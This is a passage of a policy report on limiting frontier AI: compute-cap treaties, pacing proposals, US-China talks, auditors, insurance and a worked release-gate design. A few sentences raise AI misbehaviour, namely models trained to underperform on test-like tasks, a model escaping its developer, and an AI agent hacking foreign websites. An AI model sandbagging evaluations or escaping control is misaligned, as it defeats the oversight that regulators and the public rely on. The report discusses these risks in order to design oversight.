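The fullest proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

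MIRI's draft sets three levels, measured by the total number of operations in a training run:

1. Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and officials monitor the run.
3. Below 10²², there is no restriction.

These limits would forbid training even models far below the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computing power each year. For the second reason, they would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

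The draft places few limits on deployment, since developers could keep running today's AI. If a model with strong hacking abilities already existed when the agreement took effect, the draft would not have stopped anyone from selling it.

To verify the limits, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Verifying the research ban would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

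The limit of 16 chips leaves a small gap. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips to carry out a run that needed approval, but would have trouble completing a forbidden one before the chips were out of date. Linking many hidden groups of chips would be faster, so enforcement depends on finding most of the chips.

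Tracking AI chips is difficult even for a government that wants to do it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling of chips to China. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which could also make it easier to check compliance with a treaty.

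An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. States that stayed out or cheated would face export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's mixture of trade bans and payments, and it might well work on a small country that needs foreign chips. It would work much less well on the United States or China, because if either broke the agreement, the other's main remedy would be to break it too.

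Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet. A slowdown does have some public support, at least in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

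### Pacing instead of stopping

Other proposals would slow developers without halting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making them safer. He links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety rules. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with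 authoritarian ones.

The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *The New Indian Express*. One level is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, for which Amodei cites the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei considers a global pause unlikely.

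In November the head of Anthropic proposed that American law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. The law would also allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

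The waiting period limits internal use, so it slows research as well as sales. Two successive waits could take four to six months, while ChinaTalk estimates the American lead over China at six to seven months. The actual loss of time would be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days unilaterally, and it has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January.

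The plan has inspectors and a penalty within one country, but so far it has neither between countries. If China accepted a speed limit, somebody would have to inspect its laboratories, but the embedded evaluators Amodei describes work with the consent of the companies or under the laws of their own governments.

*The New Indian Express* also criticises the plan, using a model of a two-state race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four situations, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The newspaper argues that Amodei assumes this situation, and that in the model it ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. If so, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more for an agreement than tighter export controls. The model doesn't show how much a real government's fears would change, but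 sharing evidence is also far cheaper than tightening controls.

### Inspectors, sovereignty and concentrated power

A government that admits inspectors to its data centres risks losing secrets, because inspectors who can tell what a chip is computing may also learn how a rival trains its models or what its military is working on. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually report the type of work without revealing its content, but a state would have to admit foreign inspectors until such devices exist.

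States have agreed to intrusive inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. This suggests that governments are as reluctant to use the power as to be subject to it. Routine inspections, which don't imply an accusation, have worked much better under the convention, and the continuous monitoring MIRI proposes would also be routine.

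Beijing also doubts Amodei's motive. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. The suspicion is understandable, because the plan invites cooperation while demanding tighter controls on China. A proposal that offered China something for joining, as the Multilateral Fund did, would be harder to dismiss.

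Another objection is that these agreements would concentrate power. "Dario Amodei's AI Cartel", in *The American Conservative*, objects to pacing on the grounds that strict rules favour established companies such as Anthropic. It also questions the evaluators' independence and reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Legislators could address the concern about independence by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

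The first problem is harder, and it is worse under MIRI's draft than under Amodei's plan. If nobody could train a large new model while existing ones stayed in use, the companies with the best models would face no new competitors. Access to AI infrastructure would help other countries use AI, but not produce it.

MIRI's draft would also concentrate power in two governments, which would decide how much AI everyone else could develop. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian misuse, though they think the current race creates more. They also argue that an agreement among few parties can change its rules faster. But the Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can be flexible without giving two countries control, since decisions to tighten its schedule need majorities among both developed and developing members. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central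 role, according to *Yeni Şafak*'s "China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance".

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that both sides scheduled the next round of talks for November. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom noted at the time.

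Those details matter because a government can only pass on what it knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites would likely trigger a notification. In the United States, California's law requires companies to report such incidents, but Congress had not passed a national equivalent by early December.

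The dialogue between the United States and China had produced modest results by then. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to addressing deployment, and it concerns how to test a model rather than whether to withhold one.

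Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would restrict how militaries use AI, whoever made the model. But he described no means of verifying it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's. In the more general Chinese account, *Global Times*' "Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations" (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control.

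*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) claims that the two leaders also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions this, so the claim deserves little weight unless a government publishes the terms.

The two countries continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

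## What the cases have in common, and designs that could hold

The table scores the nine cases on the six tests and on timing. "Yes" means the limit meets the test. The row for Congress scores the bills as written. The last row scores the Montreal Protocol because no treaty yet limits the release of AI models.

| Case | Power to stop | Checkable trigger | Outside decider | Costly breach | Rivals covered | No cheap exit | Timing |
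|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No: only Anthropic could stop itself | No: ambiguous tests that Anthropic judged | No: its own executives | No: mainly reputation | No: Anthropic alone | No: it rewrote the policy | Before release, but it ended before the costly levels |
| Models held back in 2026 | No: the developer's own choice | Partly: OpenAI had a written trigger but ran the tests | No: the developer | Partly: risk of lawsuits and new rules | No: rivals could release | No: reversible at will | Mostly before release |
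| US order of June 2026 | Yes: both models went offline within hours | No: no published standard | Partly: a cabinet secretary, perhaps not impartial | Yes: criminal penalties, and a breach would be visible | No: one developer | Partly: none for Anthropic, but one letter ended the order | Three days after release |
| Federal review and accord | Partly: officials can ask, with other powers behind them | No: secret benchmark | Partly: the NSA rates a model but has no veto | Partly: contracts and export orders at risk | Partly: US companies that take part | No: both are voluntary | Before release, but silence means release |
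| New York and California laws | No: neither act allows it | Partly: a framework in the developer's own words | No: the developer sets the thresholds | No: small fines | Partly: large developers in the state | No: the developer can rewrite its framework | Reports before release, fines afterwards |
| Bills in Congress | Yes, on paper | Partly: figures for the harm, none for its likelihood | Yes: a secretary, the NSA or a judge | Partly: prison terms in one bill, but fixed fines | Partly: weak against foreign labs | Yes: developers cannot rewrite a statute | None seems to have passed by December 2026 |
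| EU AI Act | Yes: withdrawal from the EU market | Partly: computing power is checkable, unacceptable risk is not | Yes: the Commission | Partly: 3% of turnover, and perhaps the market | Partly: everyone who sells in the EU | Partly: a developer can stay out | Mostly after release, and a year after the duties began |
| China's approval rule | Yes: officials can suspend or block a service | Partly: a published standard, mostly on content | Yes: the internet regulator | Yes: loss of the public market | Partly: all public services in China, but not published weights | Partly: publish weights or sell abroad | Before release, in practice |
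| Ozone treaty | Partly: other states can restrict trade | Yes: instruments detect the gas | Yes: a committee of parties | Yes, for most states: trade bans | Yes: every UN member | Partly: a state can leave but risks its trade | Before the phase-out, though one breach lasted six years |

No AI limit gets a full "yes" for either its trigger or its coverage of rivals. Governments have found it easier to get the power to stop a release than to define in advance when they would use it.

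### How limits become partial, late or advisory

A limit usually covers what the people who set it can easily reach. The Commerce Department wrote to one company, and China's regulator required approval for chatbots but not for model weights. These gaps matter because developers can shift their effort to whatever the rule doesn't cover. In Gan's model, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rule makes each lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also put more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. If the labs are also under a shared limit on that research, the risk falls to 4%.

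The model gives a similar result when a limit covers only one lab. If that lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of the one achieved when the same pace binds all three labs. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the ratios deserve more attention than the percentages.

The ozone treaty avoided this problem because countries that stayed outside it could lose trade. China's rule partly avoids it because the reward for cheating would be access to Chinese customers, which the regulator controls.

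Limits come late when officials must first establish what a model can do and then obtain the power to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Congress was still working on a law more than a year later. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from the same package as the FRONTIER Act passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

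Evidence may also arrive more slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluator METR, that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and China's first approvals both came in time because somebody already had the authority to say no.

Limits stay advisory when the party that makes the promise also decides whether to keep it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

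Publishing a framework doesn't do much to bind a developer either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their plans for preventing a loss of control. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, nine scored 10% or less, and it was unclear whether any of them had to have the measures in place before a model became dangerous. The June order, the EU's powers and China's approvals are different because officials can act without the developer's consent.

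### A gate with a clock

A statute could forbid the public release of any model above a capability threshold until a reviewer has ruled on it, and give the reviewer a fixed number of days to do so. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a similar rule in October 2026. Her framework would require independent auditors to verify that a developer had met federal safeguards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

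China provides the best evidence that a required review before deployment can apply to every competitor in a market without destroying the industry, although its tests mostly cover content. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 suggests that a review need not take months.

Requiring approval before a model goes on sale works badly when the reviewer is short of staff, whether the law treats a missed deadline as approval or refusal. Legislators could make that default depend on the model's test score. A model with a low score could be sold once the deadline passed, while one with a high score would have to wait for a decision, and its developer could ask a judge to set a new deadline. This still requires a test that separates dangerous models from others, so someone has to replace the test once most new models score high on it.

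### Penalties that grow with the company

Tying a fine to revenue keeps it from weakening as a company grows, but suspending sales of the model matches the penalty more exactly to the gain from releasing early. Suppose a developer gains 30 days of sales by releasing early, and the regulator has an even chance of catching it. A suspension of more than 60 days would make early release unprofitable on average, whether the model earns $1 million a day or $100 million.

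Anthropic's compliance in June is the best evidence for this approach, although the threat of criminal charges makes it hard to know how much the lost sales mattered. But a suspension also hurts customers, so officials may hesitate to order one, and a developer that expects this will take the threat less seriously. Returning customers to the previous version, one of the milder steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, would remove the developer's gain while keeping the service running.

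Suspending sales has no effect on a model that a developer uses only for its own research, or on weights it gives away. In those cases, the fine would have to be based on the whole company's revenue or on what it spent on training.

### Testers whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss

The best evidence on independent testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on 473 plants. Half kept the usual system. In the other half:

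- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Technicians rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant was not paying them. That suggests the incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty. Duflo and her colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell which ones caused these results.

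AI developers still choose their own evaluators, though some have given those evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR from publishing anything outside narrow categories such as customer data, and that METR may publicly dispute any deletion. But no law requires Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

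OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less access than Sam Altman had promised.

An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may soften its findings, and so may staff who fear for their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

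Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors, but they do not yet recommend one. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI's reported annual revenue of $70 billion would raise $70 million. For comparison, they put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

Qualified auditors are scarcer than money to pay them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier models at the start of 2026, and many experts own shares in the developers. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if only two organisations can do the job. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a model's tendency to deceive, so the same reform would probably achieve less for AI than it did in Gujarat.

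### Promises that start when enough rivals sign

A developer could sign a limit that takes effect only once its rivals have signed too. In the two-developer game, A then risks nothing by signing, because the limit never takes effect if B doesn't sign. The ozone treaty used this mechanism, and its trade bans gave countries another reason to join.

The threshold protects a developer from being the only one to wait, but it doesn't stop anyone from cheating afterwards. In Gan's calibration, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes about 33 times as much risk as would justify it for the whole industry. Most of that difference comes from the lab's fear of losing the commercial prize. Signatories would therefore need inspectors and penalties. They might also need legal advice, since an agreement between competitors to slow down can raise antitrust problems.

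*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a technical way to keep such promises. A developer would lock its chips into an agreed set of rules for a fixed period if its rival did the same. The chips could prove to the rival that the lock was on, and even their owner could not remove it. Each side would renew its lock well before it expired, so a failure to renew would warn the other. Frontier developers would first have to install such chips widely.

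The threshold for entry into force is also difficult to set. If the agreement can take effect without a close competitor, that company can stay out and take the signatories' customers. But requiring every close competitor to sign gives each of them a veto. Governments could weaken the veto by refusing to buy from developers that stay out.

### Cloud and chip suppliers as enforcers

Frontier models need large data centres, so a law could forbid cloud companies from running a covered model without a certificate. The regulator could then stop a deployment without the developer's cooperation. This is the only option that could physically interrupt a developer's internal use of a model, provided the developer rents its computers.

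None of the nine cases used this method, so the evidence for it is indirect. A supplier would have to know what its customers' chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues describe "compute accounting", which means systematically tracking computing power to check that a developer used it as claimed, but consider it technically hard to do well. Closer monitoring would also give the supplier access to its customers' confidential work.

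Some suppliers have little reason to enforce a limit. Google, for example, develops models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Legislators could fine the supplier as well as the developer, and require outside inspectors in data centres that a developer owns. For open-weight models, cloud companies could refuse to host forbidden copies on a large scale, but they could not stop people from running copies on a few machines of their own or in a data centre in a country that ignored the rule.

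### Liability and compulsory insurance

A government could make developers pay for the damage their models cause and require them to insure against it. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect the developer, raise its premium or refuse to cover a release. The US nuclear industry has worked this way for decades. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds.

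Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that whether such a mandate reduces harm depends on its details. He prefers one that covers only a few frontier developers and only catastrophic risks, with policies of about $2 billion or more. Developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or governments would make the insurance industry create a joint pool. Developers could not use a subsidiary as their insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not finance the research.

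The premium alone would probably not restrain a leading developer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the coverage limit on policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, roughly one day of OpenAI's reported revenue. The insurer's conditions and its power to refuse coverage would matter more.

Insurers have priced some rare disasters well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic took them by surprise. They also find it hard to reduce losses from deliberate crime, so insurance is better suited to the risk that a model escapes its developer than to the risk that criminals misuse it. An insurer can also save money by helping its client avoid blame instead of preventing harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers disclose too little for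 victims to establish who is responsible.

Trout proposes strict liability, which makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless. The duty of care in the Senate draft that Stan describes might leave more room for argument, because courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Even strict liability can't make a company or its insurer pay for damage that exceeds their assets.

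### Release in stages, with a way back

In a staged release, a developer can return to an earlier stage if something goes wrong, unless it has already published the weights. Mythos and Astra show that developers can earn money from vetted customers while withholding dangerous functions from the public. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*).

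A developer can change a model after a reviewer approves it. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, and automated checks that the service still runs the approved version.

Staging does not limit internal use, because it restricts only people outside the company. Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. A government could delay it by requiring developers to first offer any model above the threshold as a hosted service for several months without a serious incident.

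### The two-developer game again

In the game, each developer gets 5 if both wait and 3 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each option changes some of these payoffs.

| Option | Effect on the payoffs | Reaches internal use? | Reaches open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with a clock | Makes the 8 and the 3 unavailable until the ruling | Only if the law counts it as deployment | Yes, before publication |
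| Larger penalty or suspension | Lowers the 8 and the 3 | Fines do, suspensions of sales do not | Fines do, but copies remain |
| Independent testers | Lower the 8 and the 3 by making punishment more likely | Yes, with access inside the company | Only before publication |
| Threshold of signatories | Removes the 1, because nobody has to wait alone | If members can check it | If every close rival signs |
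| Cloud and chip suppliers | Lower the 8 and the 3 | Yes, on rented or inspected machines | Only large-scale hosting |
| Compulsory insurance | Lowers the 8 and the 3 through premiums and conditions | If liability extends to it | Yes, if the developer is liable for copies |
| Staged release | Raises the 5 and the 1 | No | Delays publication |

The options work better together. In the original game, an expected penalty above 3 makes each developer wait. With a fine of 8, the chance of punishment must exceed 37.5%. Suppose a developer that delays public release can earn 2 from vetted partners. Waiting is then worth 7 if the rival also waits and 3 if it does not, so an expected penalty above 1 is enough. The same fine now works if the chance of punishment is above 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but real regulators face the same trade-off, and staged sales may be cheaper to arrange than better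 detection.

### One design from test to release

Suppose a developer has finished a model called Kestrel, and a statute combines most of these options. The scores and deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Registration.** The developer registers Kestrel before giving it access to company code or research computers. The regulator assigns two testing organisations by lot, pays them from a levy and gives them access like an employee's.
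2. **Testing.** Each organisation gives Kestrel 100 unpublished tasks that involve breaking into defended systems. A model that completes fewer than 10 may go on sale after 30 days even if the reviewer hasn't replied. One that completes more than 30 must wait for a ruling. Scores in between allow the reviewer another 30 days, after which the developer may release. Kestrel completes 42 tasks in one test and 38 in the other.
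3. **Decision.** The reviewer has until day 45. It lets vetted defenders use the full model, lets the public use a version with filters that the testers could not break, and forbids publication of the weights. The same terms apply to every model that scores above 30. If the reviewer had missed the deadline, only the vetted defenders could have used Kestrel while a judge set a new date.
4. **Appeal.** The developer has 10 days to appeal to a court that can see classified evidence, and the court has 20 days to rule. The restrictions stay in force, but sales of the permitted versions continue.
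5. **Release.** Cloud companies may run only the certified version. The order expires after 90 days unless the reviewer shows that the full model would still give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. A developer that breaks the terms loses sales of the model for at least twice as long as it broke them.

The public would wait 45 days for Kestrel. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by an estimated four months, so the wait would take up a little over a third of that lead. To keep rivals from taking advantage of the delay, the statute could take effect only once every jurisdiction with a leading developer had passed the same rule. China might not pass it, so the statute might never take effect. Legislators could instead begin with the United States and the EU, and accept that the scheme would mostly give defenders more time.

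The developer could still cheat. It could register late, because internal use grows gradually, or train Kestrel to do badly on tasks that look like tests. It could also give the weights to an affiliate abroad. Testers with access to training records would have a fair chance of noticing the first two, but they might not learn of the third until the weight files appeared.

A state could cheat more easily. It could let its intelligence agencies use Kestrel in secret, mark a national champion's tests leniently, or stop funding the testers when a rival country caught up. Domestic courts might correct some of this. Other states' main recourse would be to leave the scheme, which would hurt everyone.

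### Errors, incumbents and political abuse

Any gate will block some useful models. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and 2 are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will flag an average of 1.8 of each a year, so half the models it stops are harmless. It will also miss one dangerous model every five years on average. A second test with different weaknesses reduces the false alarms. Partner sales and short deadlines reduce the harm from those that remain, but a hospital or a small software company may still wait weeks for a useful, harmless tool.

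Established companies could also use the rules against newcomers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups might abandon products because they cannot manage even a basic audit. A threshold based on capability exempts most of them, and a levy based on revenue keeps costs low for the rest. In Gan's model, however, fewer competitors mean a slower race, and the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Regulators worried about catastrophe might therefore welcome a more concentrated market, which is a good reason not to let them decide who enters it.

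Political abuse is harder to prevent. The administration that took Fable offline was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and an official with permanent power to block deployment would have more chances to retaliate against a developer. The Kestrel design limits this risk by using a numerical trigger, the same terms for every developer and an early appeal. But narrow powers can also take effect too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent, but those tools would give officials more discretion.

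A fixed trigger protects developers from a hostile government but may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Legislators could let officials act outside the trigger for perhaps 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer, though two weeks would still be enough to ruin a competitor's launch.
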